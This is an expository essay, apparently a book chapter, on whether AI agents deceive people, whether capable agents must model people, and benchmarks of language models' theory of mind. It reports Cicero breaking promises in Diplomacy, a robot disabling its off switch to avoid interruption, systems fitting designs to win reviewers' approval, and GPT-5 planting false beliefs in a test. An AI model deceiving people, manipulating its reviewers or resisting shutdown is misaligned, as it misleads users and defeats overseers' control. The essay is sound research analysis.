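A deliberate deceiver may have to understand false belief, as Keller and Eisenmann argue, but many deceivers don't set out to deceive anyone. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of males of other species by imitating those species' females, and eat the males that come. Selection favoured females whose flashes brought in food. Searcy and Nowicki's definition in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005) covers such cases. Roughly, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds in a way that would suit a situation that doesn't exist, and the response benefits the sender. The definition doesn't depend on the sender's mind, and Miller's two-state machine that waits for its partner to commit comes close to satisfying it.

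A bluff made at the right frequency works by keeping the opponent ignorant, without giving him a false belief. If he knows that one bet in three is a bluff, he has the correct probability when he folds, but he can't tell whether this bet is a bluff. DeepNash's bluff with a Scout was different, because the human player apparently mistook the weak piece for the strongest one and acted on the error.

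Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a stricter definition of deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). An agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes her to believe a false claim that it does not itself believe. The paper defines belief and intention by how they affect choices. Roughly, someone believes a claim if she acts as she would if she had observed that it was true, and would act differently if she had observed that it was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect is a reason for its choice, so that it would have no reason to prefer that action if the effect were certain to happen anyway.

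The firefly fails this test if her flash is a fixed response, because she would flash the same way even if the male were already on his way down. The Scout's chase might pass. A researcher could replay the position many times, including against an opponent who would send out his Spy regardless, and see whether DeepNash still chose the chase. If it chose the chase only when that drew out the Spy, the opponent's mistake was the reason for the move in Ward's sense. DeepNash could pass without any concept of belief, because the test measures only how its choices vary. Such a program could deceive in the kinds of situation its training had covered, but to invent a new deception for a new person, it would have to predict what she would conclude.

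Cicero shows why the condition about the agent's own beliefs matters. Its designers meant its messages to be honest, and had the language model write them from the moves Cicero was planning at the time. But Cicero could later change its plans without warning the people it had written to. Peter Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone entered the North Sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise.

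## Whether a capable agent must represent people at all

The coffee robot represented a person as a 0.01 chance of shutdown, and a pricing program's table records a rival's price but nothing about its aims. Each does a single job, and a machine that could do many jobs among people might need far more information about them, or it might manage with trained reactions to whatever is in front of it. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour does not require stored representations, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. If he was right, engineers could perhaps build a very capable machine that contained no information about people.

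### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that Brooks's idea fails for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They showed that someone could work out these probabilities by giving such an agent enough goals and watching its choices, so the agent must contain that information.

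The proof rests on assumptions about the environment, the goals and the agent:

- The environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
- A goal specifies a state or action that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained into a sequence, and the agent may have several sequences to choose from. A maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.
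- The agent sees which state it is in and never chooses at random. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

The estimate P̂ that an observer can get from the agent's choices then satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose P is 0.3 and the agent always has at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance of success. The error is then at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.022 for goals of depth 1,001. If the agent has at least half the best possible chance at depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.029. So an agent can fail often at very long goals and still have to contain accurate information about its surroundings.

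The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a delivery robot rings the bell at a locked door, and each time the caretaker has a three in ten chance of opening it, whatever happened before. The robot can achieve its goal in two ways. If it turns left first, it succeeds when the caretaker opens the door at most *k* times in ten rings. If it turns right first, it succeeds when she opens it more than *k* times. It can't influence how often she opens the door, so only its first turn affects its chances.

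| *k* | Chance she opens at most *k* times (left) | Chance she opens more than *k* times (right) | Better first turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | right |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | right |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | left |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | left |

An observer who knows nothing about the caretaker can offer the robot each value of *k* from 0 to 10 and see where it switches from right to left. It switches at 3, and 3 divided by 10 gives the probability of 0.3.

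The observer's estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. If the robot only has to reach 60 per cent of the best possible chance, it may turn left when *k* is 2, since 0.383 is 62 per cent of 0.617. But it still has to turn right when *k* is 1 and left when *k* is 3, so the estimate will be either 0.2 or 0.3. Offering bets on more rings narrows the range.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still close to the true ones on average, and got closer as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

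People often cite the good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) for the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that a certain kind of optimal controller doesn't act at random. A controller that did the same thing in every state would count as a model by that standard.

### What the theorem implies about people

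The 0.3 in the example is a fact about a person. An agent that reaches a wide range of goals must contain information about how people respond, if their responses affect whether it succeeds. If the caretaker opens more often when the robot is carrying a parcel, the robot needs separate probabilities for arriving with and without one. Brooks's agent stores nothing about people, so it could not do well on all of these bets.

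But the robot doesn't need to represent the caretaker as a person or know that she is tired of the bell. Like the porter who blocks a corridor, she enters the calculation only as a probability. The theorem therefore requires no more than the second of the five degrees of understanding, in which the robot treats her as part of the environment.

Some theories hold that the complexity of social life drove the evolution of intelligence. Richens and colleagues reply that even simple navigation goals in a world with only one agent would force that agent to learn a world model, which can then support other abilities, including social cognition. This is a reasonable account of how social cognition could begin. But a world model that can support reasoning about minds need not represent any minds; for example, an agent that perfectly predicts how doors behave may never ascribe a belief to anyone.

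Some agents don't even need the predictions. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the probabilities from the choices of a myopic agent, one that cares only about the result of its next action. Having a single goal also greatly reduces what an agent must know. When Russell's robot disables its switch on a ten-step job with a discount factor of 0.95, an observer learns only that the risk of shutdown is above about 0.0057 per step. The LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about ...* generalises this to agents that maximise one reward. In almost every environment, an observer can learn only the one action that the best policy specifies for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits, whereas the exact probabilities would take infinitely many. The theorem is therefore about versatile agents, but a machine can come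 into conflict with people without being versatile.

### Hidden beliefs and people who learn

The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, but nobody can see another person's beliefs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random. Randomness makes the estimate less precise. For example, if the true probability is 0.35, there are twenty attempts, and the agent has at least 80 per cent of the best possible chance of success, the estimate could be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. If the agent only needs half the best possible chance, it can toss a coin over every bet, and an observer can't learn the probability from its choices.

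Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required. Bets between two sequences are enough, such as a choice between the door opening on each of *r* rings and staying shut on each of *s* rings.

The extension doesn't prove that a capable agent must know what people believe. Beliefs are a hidden part of the state, but the goals in Cifuentes's proof refer directly to hidden states. An agent that could reliably make the caretaker believe it is a courier would need probabilities for how her beliefs change. An agent whose goals mention only things it can observe, such as an open door, might not need them. Cifuentes accepts that an agent can be optimal for goals like these without knowing the underlying world. He also warns that his result may fail if the agent has to hurry, because in his proof it wanders at random until it gets back to the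 right place.

The assumption that probabilities never change is harder to reconcile with people, because people learn. If the caretaker gets tired of the bell, the chance that she opens on the tenth ring depends on the first nine, and the figures in the table are wrong. Including her past experience in the state would make the probabilities fixed again. But the robot could then never return to the state in which she had not yet heard the bell, and the proof requires that it can get from any state to any other. Deaths and published secrets also violate this requirement, because they can't be undone.

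An agent among people who adapt probably needs more information than one among doors and motors. Richens and colleagues expect the limits on agents to be stricter in more realistic environments, where an agent can't see everything and the past matters, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The agent may also lack information about rare events, and human intervention is often rare. Suppose an operator reaches for the off switch once in 500 steps, and the agent faces the same kind of bet on how often she will do so. For up to 346 steps, it is more likely than not that she never does, so an agent that bets correctly will behave as if the chance were zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a limited agent need not learn about very unlikely events. An agent that had not learned about the operator would be easy to interrupt, since it would have no reason to disable the switch, but agents that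 plan further ahead do learn about such events.

### Reading a state and using it

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to look inside it, and most of this work concerns language models and similar networks.

In these studies, "world model" often has a weaker meaning than it does in reinforcement learning. *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that researchers who look inside networks mean a representation from which someone could reconstruct the current state of the world, whereas in reinforcement learning the term means a model that predicts what happens next. A photograph of a chessboard would be a world model in the first sense, even though it does not contain the rules of chess.

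The best-known case is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues presented in 2023. In Othello, players place discs to trap lines of the opponent's discs and turn them over. Li and colleagues trained a network with about 25 million adjustable numbers to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the lists of moves. They then trained a probe, a small program for reading a fact from a network's internal activity, and used it to work out which discs lay on which squares. Their probe was fairly complex, but Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found that a much simpler one worked if it classified discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

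A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds, just as a tree's rings record past rainfall without the tree using that record. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard precautions. Researchers can train the same probe on random labels, because a probe that does well on those has memorised the words. They can also remove the information from the network and see whether its predictions get worse.

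Li and colleagues also edited Othello-GPT's internal activity to fit a different arrangement of discs, and its predictions changed to fit the edited board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer had some effect and that repeating the edit across layers worked better. The edits showed that the network's predictions depended on its internal encoding of the board, which decoding alone could not have shown.

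Such edits also need controls. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the target without damaging everything else. In a model that predicts events over time, the edit must also produce the intended course of events, not just change the next output. The researcher has to compare it with a random edit, an edit to the wrong target, and no edit.

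Early tests of behaviour gave less favourable results. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on directions for taxi rides in New York. It almost always gave legal turns, but the map implied by its routes contained streets that don't exist, and it often failed when the researchers forced it to take detours. They also tested Othello networks. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a network trained on championship games might predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games did not have this fault, so the training data affect whether a network learns the board or only common sequences of moves.

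### Recent results

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the case for represented states. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found similar features across models. The first result is therefore unlikely to have been peculiar to one network, though this evidence comes from decoding, which does not show that the models use the features.

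*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) includes both kinds of evidence for ordinary language. The researchers trained probes on controlled sentences about where things are relative to each other. The probes also worked, well above chance, on more natural sentences in English, Italian, Spanish and French. Pushing the network's activity along the directions the probes found raised or lowered the probability of the correct word, most strongly in the middle layers. So the network's predictions depend on this information, at least for spatial layouts.

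Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT had learned the rules as well as the board. Their probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish between placing a disc on an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and moving out of turn. The total probability that the network gave to illegal moves stayed low but rose during the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at the 58th move. They also built a label-free detector that measures how far the network's internal activity moves from one turn to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their evidence about rules still comes only from decoding, because they have not yet tested whether pushing the activity towards a violation makes the network break the rule.

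On the other side, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets, and it predicted orbits well even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have needed few examples, but this one produced forces that fit no sensible law, and the law it seemed to follow changed depending on which data it had received.

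The same researchers ran a test with Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games and checked how it labelled others. A network that organises its information by boards should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to different boards. The networks instead tended to group games by which moves were legal next, so they would tend to give the same label to different boards that allow the same moves. Vafa and colleagues think this approach avoids a weakness of probes, which may find several descriptions of the state inside a network but can't show which of them the network relies on.

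Results on tasks closer to an agent's work are also mixed. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could keep a simulated world running, which meant updating its state as events happened and making later events respect earlier ones. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) reports that language models in its planning test lost track of the state and attempted impossible actions more than an agent with an explicit world model did, but it cautions against treating this as a general conclusion about language models.

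Another kind of evidence comes from asking a language model to write its world model as a program. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) compared 134 working models of games with reference versions. Only 28 matched exactly. The average score was 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards including the right structure and penalises adding anything else, and the usual fault was extra structure. However, some situations allow more than one reasonable description, and a system may predict well using information it can't write down correctly.

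These results can be reconciled if language models contain information about the state of the things they describe and use some of it, but often through a collection of local rules that fail in unfamiliar conditions. A machine like this would predict people decently in ordinary situations but unreliably when they do something unusual. According to research that Keller and Eisenmann review, even some mistakes about what people believe may come from weak information about objects, such as the fact that people can see what is inside a transparent bag.

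None of these experiments measured how much language models represent about people, but language models are more likely than other systems to represent something about them. People wrote most of the models' training text, largely about other people. To predict how a complaint to a landlord continues, a network has to learn something about tenants and landlords. Engineers who wanted a system without such information would have to leave it out deliberately.

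### Leaving people out on purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky described one such design, the behaviorist genie, on the website Arbital. He used "genie" for an AI that carries out orders one at a time. A behaviorist genie is one that its designers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of simple models allows. It might represent an engineer as an object that walks about and types commands, but could not work out what she would find convincing. Yudkowsky thought such a system could still be very good at physics and engineering. He hoped the restriction would make it harder for the system to manipulate its programmers and would stop it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer.

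*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes a broader case for putting more research effort into AI designs that work without models of people, mainly because such designs are easier to check. Much safety research instead tries to teach AI systems what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that designs the public transport of a new city. Before using it, people test it on invented cities and judge the results. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but a system with such a model may have fitted the design to their approval.

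Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a system's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of approved designs are good. If the system can predict what reviewers like, and presents its bad designs so well that reviewers approve 80 per cent of them, only about 53 per cent of approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

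So leaving out models of people would make it harder for a system to invent a deception for a particular person, or to make threats that depend on knowing what she values. It would not prevent manipulation that training has rewarded, because such manipulation, like the firefly's flash, requires no information about what the victim believes. To prevent that, designers would also have to keep human approval out of the training signal, and most current training of language models uses that approval.

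The restriction would also do little to prevent harm as a side effect. A machine with no information about people would always be in the position of the woman who fouled the well. Unlike the contractor with his pile driver, it would have no reason to prefer a quieter method, even one that cost no more. Designers could set physical limits, such as a maximum noise level before eight o'clock, but a list of such limits would have the same gaps as LeCun's safeguards.

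The largest drawback is that the system could not work out what people want. That rules out both Russell's remedy for the coffee robot and the general servant that knows not to freeze the coffee. Yudkowsky called the restriction severe and acknowledged that it would block some obvious ways of making a system understand its instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant also listed as an obstacle the difficulty of specifying a useful task without referring to human preferences.

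### Whether the missing model would return

A system might also rebuild what its designers left out, and the theorem gives a fairly precise reason to expect this in some jobs and not in others. A system can be fully competent without information about people if their behaviour doesn't affect whether it reaches its goals, as when it searches for a stronger alloy in a simulation. When their behaviour does affect its goals, it must learn how they respond or do badly.

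A program that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid could be trained on data that never mention people. Demand rises on weekday mornings, and it jumps at half-time in a cup final, when people switch on their kettles. A good program will learn both patterns, so it will have a model of people's habits without any concept of a person.

The same pressure applies to ascribing beliefs, though that ability would take longer to return. Suppose the caretaker stops opening the door for a robot that she has seen leave with a stolen parcel. To predict whether she'll open it, the robot has to track whether she was in the hall when it left. It could do this with only a record of where she stood, as Povinelli and Vonk said of chimpanzees, and it might never develop anything more. But if she also hears about thefts from colleagues, trusts some colleagues more than others, and forgets the thefts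 after a month, a separate rule for each case becomes clumsy. A single internal quantity that rises and falls with the evidence she has received, and predicts what she does, would work better. It would function much like a representation of her beliefs, whatever the designers called it.

Keeping such a quantity out would require designers to recognise it. A probe can find a representation they know how to look for, but failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent. The best-known removal methods delete information that a simple linear probe could read, but the network may still hold that information in a more complicated form, or relearn it if training continues. Cifuentes's result suggests that making the system act partly at random would not help much either, as long as it remained good at the relevant goals.

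It is easier to restrict a system's job than its knowledge of people. Designers can choose tasks in which people's responses make no difference, give the system only short-term goals and withhold data about its operators. Each restriction makes the system less useful, and none applies to an agent that works in an office for days at a time. If such an agent began without any model of people, the first thing it learned about them might be how often they interrupt it, which is all Russell's robot needed to know to act against them.

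## Whether language models track what others believe

An agent built on a language model would not have to start by learning how often people interrupt it, because it has probably learned a good deal about people from its training text. Researchers have tested whether such models can also track what particular people believe, and their tests measure three different abilities. Suppose an office moves a meeting from three o'clock to two while one employee, Priya, is on a train. A language model working as the office assistant might be able to:

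- answer a question about her belief, by replying "three" when a colleague asks what time Priya thinks the meeting starts;
- use her belief unprompted, by sending her a message when its only instruction is to get everyone to the meeting;
- change or preserve her belief, by leaving her off the email about the new time when its instruction is to hold the meeting without her.

Deceiving Priya on purpose requires the ability to change or preserve her beliefs. An assistant could answer every question about her correctly and still not come up with leaving her off the email. Most tests so far consist of questions, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model could deceive anyone.

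### The first passes and failures

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that the newest models he tested correctly completed many false-belief stories like the one about Sally's marble. Tomer Ullman replied the same month with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one kind of story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model he tested still answered that she believed it held chocolate, apparently because it matched the familiar story and missed the detail that changed the answer.

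Kosinski made his test stricter in the version he published in 2024. To solve a task, a model had to get eight stories right: the false-belief story, three close variants in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model that always gave the false-belief answer would solve no tasks. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the 40 tasks, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-old children. Earlier models solved 20 per cent or fewer.

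James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at spotting a faux pas, a hurtful remark made without knowing a crucial fact. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to that conclusion.

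### Answering questions about beliefs

Companies keep the inner workings and training text of models like GPT-4 private, so outsiders can't check whether a test story was in the training text. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. One character puts an object in a box, say, and another moves it to a basket, either in front of the first character or while he is away. The versions also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so a model can't succeed by repeating the most recent one. The text stops just before the final word, as in "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

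log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket).

If a model gives the box a probability of 0.6 and the basket 0.2, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. They should be above zero when John missed the move and below zero when he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average model 56.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The 613 people who each read one of the same stories were right 82.7 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's size. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, so their results show what a network can learn about beliefs from text but are little evidence of how well the best current models can do.

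In the same study, models and people both chose the book's old location more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", perhaps because writers tend to use "thinks" when the belief may be wrong. A model can therefore get some false-belief stories right because of the verb. The verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but people were far more sensitive than any model to what John had seen.

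People also change their minds, and a story with one fixed belief doesn't test whether a model can track the change. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, generated conversations in which a belief changes at a known point. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager tells him it needs 24 hours' notice. Six models answered questions with four options each. They averaged 63.9 per cent on what a character believed after the change but 27.7 per cent on what the character had believed before it, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The best model reached 40.9 per cent on the earlier beliefs. One of the smaller models scored 12.1 per cent, so far below guessing that it must have been choosing a particular wrong answer, presumably the new belief.

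A model with this weakness could say what Alex believes now, but might not be able to explain why he turned up without a booking. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to write the conversations and did not test people on them. None of the six models was among the leaders in 2026.

A model can also answer correctly while getting the rest of the story wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may answer that Bob will look in the box, and yet, when someone asks it to list what everyone believes, write that Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, had models write such lists for 895 short stories and compared them with reference lists containing 22,343 statements in all. The score, called F1, combines the share of the model's statements that match the reference list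 (P) with the share of the reference list that the model found (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If a model writes ten statements of which six match, and these cover six of the twelve in the reference list, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.55. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.62. All the models were better at listing the facts of a story than at listing what each character believed. When the researchers supplied the statements, the models correctly labelled the information as private, shared or public only 56 to 75 per cent of the time. One model, Gemma-3 27B, came second at writing out beliefs but last of nine at answering ordinary questions about the same stories.

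The rankings in this test are more reliable than the scores. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 decided which statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used a different judge, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the order of the models hardly changed.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To judge whether Priya suspects that somebody is hiding the new time from her, an assistant would need information about what she believes about other people's beliefs. Researchers usually measure how well a model can follow beliefs about beliefs by counting the layers in the question. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows that this count can be misleading. Take the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" If Amy and Ben stood together and watched Carol put the cake in the cupboard, that one event determines both what Amy thinks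 and what she thinks Ben thinks. If Ben then leaves and Amy watches Carol move the cake to the fridge, Amy's own belief depends on the second event, but her belief about Ben's belief still depends on the first.

You and colleagues therefore count events instead of layers. For a chain of *k* people, let *s*₁ be the latest event that settles what the first person believes, *s*₂ the latest event that settles what the first person thinks the second believes, and so on. The effective order of the question is the number of different events in that list:

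*r* = |{*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₖ}| ≤ *k*.

It is 1 in the first cake story and 2 in the second. You et al. checked the hardest questions in three existing tests and found that only 36.2, 6.6 and 2.5 per cent of them had a separate event for each layer. In the last test, 85 per cent of four-layer questions had the same answer as a shorter question or the object's real location, so a model could score well by following one layer or none.

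They then wrote new stories in which every layer depends on its own event. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first:

| Model | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

With their reasoning modes switched on, the same models averaged 60.5 per cent on four-layer questions. In a small pilot, people got 6.7 per cent of the four-layer questions right, but they could not reread the stories while answering, so the pilot doesn't show that the models are better. With reasoning still on, the models' average rose to 83.2 per cent when they only had to record who saw what and a short conventional program looked up the answer. An engineer could therefore give an agent much of this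 ability with ordinary software, even if the language model alone lacks it.

### Using a belief unprompted

Matthew Riemer and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, a position paper first posted in 2024. Psychologists can test people's theory of mind by asking them to predict what someone will do, because people normally act on their predictions, but models don't reliably do so. A model might predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock, and then play scissors. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They found that many open-weight models predicted well but adapted badly, even to very simple partners.

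Another test from 2024, *SimpleToM*, found a similar gap within stories. In one, a shopper picks up a can of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. Most models correctly answered that she didn't know about the mould, but often failed to predict that she would pay for the can.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested adaptation directly by having models and people play repeated games against the same algorithms. In one game the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Over 150 rounds, the algorithm playing the employer took into account how the employee would react to its choices. Some models played only with the rules and the record of past rounds. Others also received an instruction to predict the employer's next choice before making their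 own. Here are the average payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Player | Chooses straight away | Predicts first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | not tested |
| People | 0.55 | not tested |

Without the instruction, DeepSeek's model worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8 per cent, although the employer could learn to expect them not to work. Older models could therefore use a prediction when told to make one, but did not do so unprompted. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did about as well as people even without the instruction.

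GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so these last two models can hardly have earned more by foreseeing those choices. Across all the groups, players who changed their own choice more often earned more, so the instruction to predict first may have helped mostly by stopping the models from shirking every time.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors against three algorithms at levels 0, 1 and 2, where each higher level responds to the move it expects from the level below. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three. As the opponent's level rose, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did better.

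This is a good answer to Riemer's complaint for GPT-5, which adapted to its opponents without a hint. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 ascribed beliefs to them. Each algorithm followed a fixed rule, and a player can learn a fixed rule by trial and error, like the robot whose porter always reacts the same way. Sohail and colleagues fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the choices, and GPT-5's choices best fitted a model of a player who reasons about what the opponent expects. A good fit means that GPT-5 chose as such a player would, but it could have reached the same choices in other ways.

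### Acting to change a belief

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the Sally–Anne story round. They gave the model a false belief to produce, and let it choose the events. It could move people and objects between rooms, put objects into containers or take them out, and change the state of an object, such as a laptop's battery level. One goal was that Olivia should believe the laptop is in the break room, while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. The following steps achieve it:

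1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, so that she sees it there.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she is away.

There were 600 tasks in settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Some combined several goals, and some involved beliefs about beliefs. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly. These are the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

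| | Answered every question | Produced the belief by acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions about what others believe but much worse than people at producing those beliefs. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, and it completed 74 tasks by acting even though it had failed the questions about them. Judging by the questions alone would have placed Gemini above GPT-5 and missed that only GPT-5 did better than people at planting false beliefs.

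The comparison with people has limits. The 40 participants were online volunteers paid about £9 an hour, and they dragged pictures around a screen while the models worked in text. The researchers had switched to pictures because people in a pilot did surprisingly badly with text. GPT-5's success also varied more from one setting to another than people's did, which suggests its performance depends partly on wording.

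The task is also simpler than deceiving a real person. Characters go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. The software treats a character's belief as a record of what she has seen, so a model that keeps the same record and sends characters away at the right moment will succeed. Within those limits, GPT-5 chose steps because they would produce a particular false belief in a particular character, which the fireflies and the pricing programs do not do. It did so even with combinations of people and objects that it had probably never encountered before.

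Slater and colleagues see it as a positive sign for safety that all the models were worse at producing false beliefs than true ones. But people were also worse at it, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models. The results also don't show that the models were reluctant to mislead, because the researchers supplied every goal. The test measures whether a model can mislead someone when given that goal, and the researchers say it gives no evidence about when a model would pursue such a goal itself.

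### Evidence from inside the models

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman argue that researchers disagree about the test results partly because some are asking whether models behave as people do, while others are asking whether models carry out the same computations as people. They add that many tests do not measure theory of mind in isolation, so a model may pass or fail for other reasons. Games and planning tasks give better evidence about behaviour, but direct evidence about a model's computations can only come from looking inside the network.

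Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang used probes to test whether language models track what others believe in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). They gave models short stories about a character and a belief that might be true or false. Simple probes could determine from the network's internal activity whether the belief was true according to the story and, separately, whether it was true from the character's point of view. When the researchers pushed the activity along the directions the probes had found, the models' scores on belief questions changed considerably, so this information affected the answers.

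Even so, Povinelli and Vonk's objection to the chimpanzee experiments applies here too, because a probe may detect only that a character was out of the room, not that the character has a false belief. Researchers can rule this out only by testing stories in which absence and false belief don't occur together, such as one in which the absent character gets a phone call about the move. Changing the model's internal activity and seeing its answer change doesn't rule it out, because changing a representation of "was absent" would alter the answer too.

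Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the computation more closely in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, presented in 2026. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, and may or may not see what the other does. The researchers copied pieces of the model's internal activity from one story into another and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. They concluded that the model labels each character, object and state by its order of appearance and stores the labels together. When asked about a character's belief, the model uses the character's and object's labels to look up the right state. If the story says that one character can see the other, the model creates another label for this and uses it to update the observer's beliefs with what the other character did.

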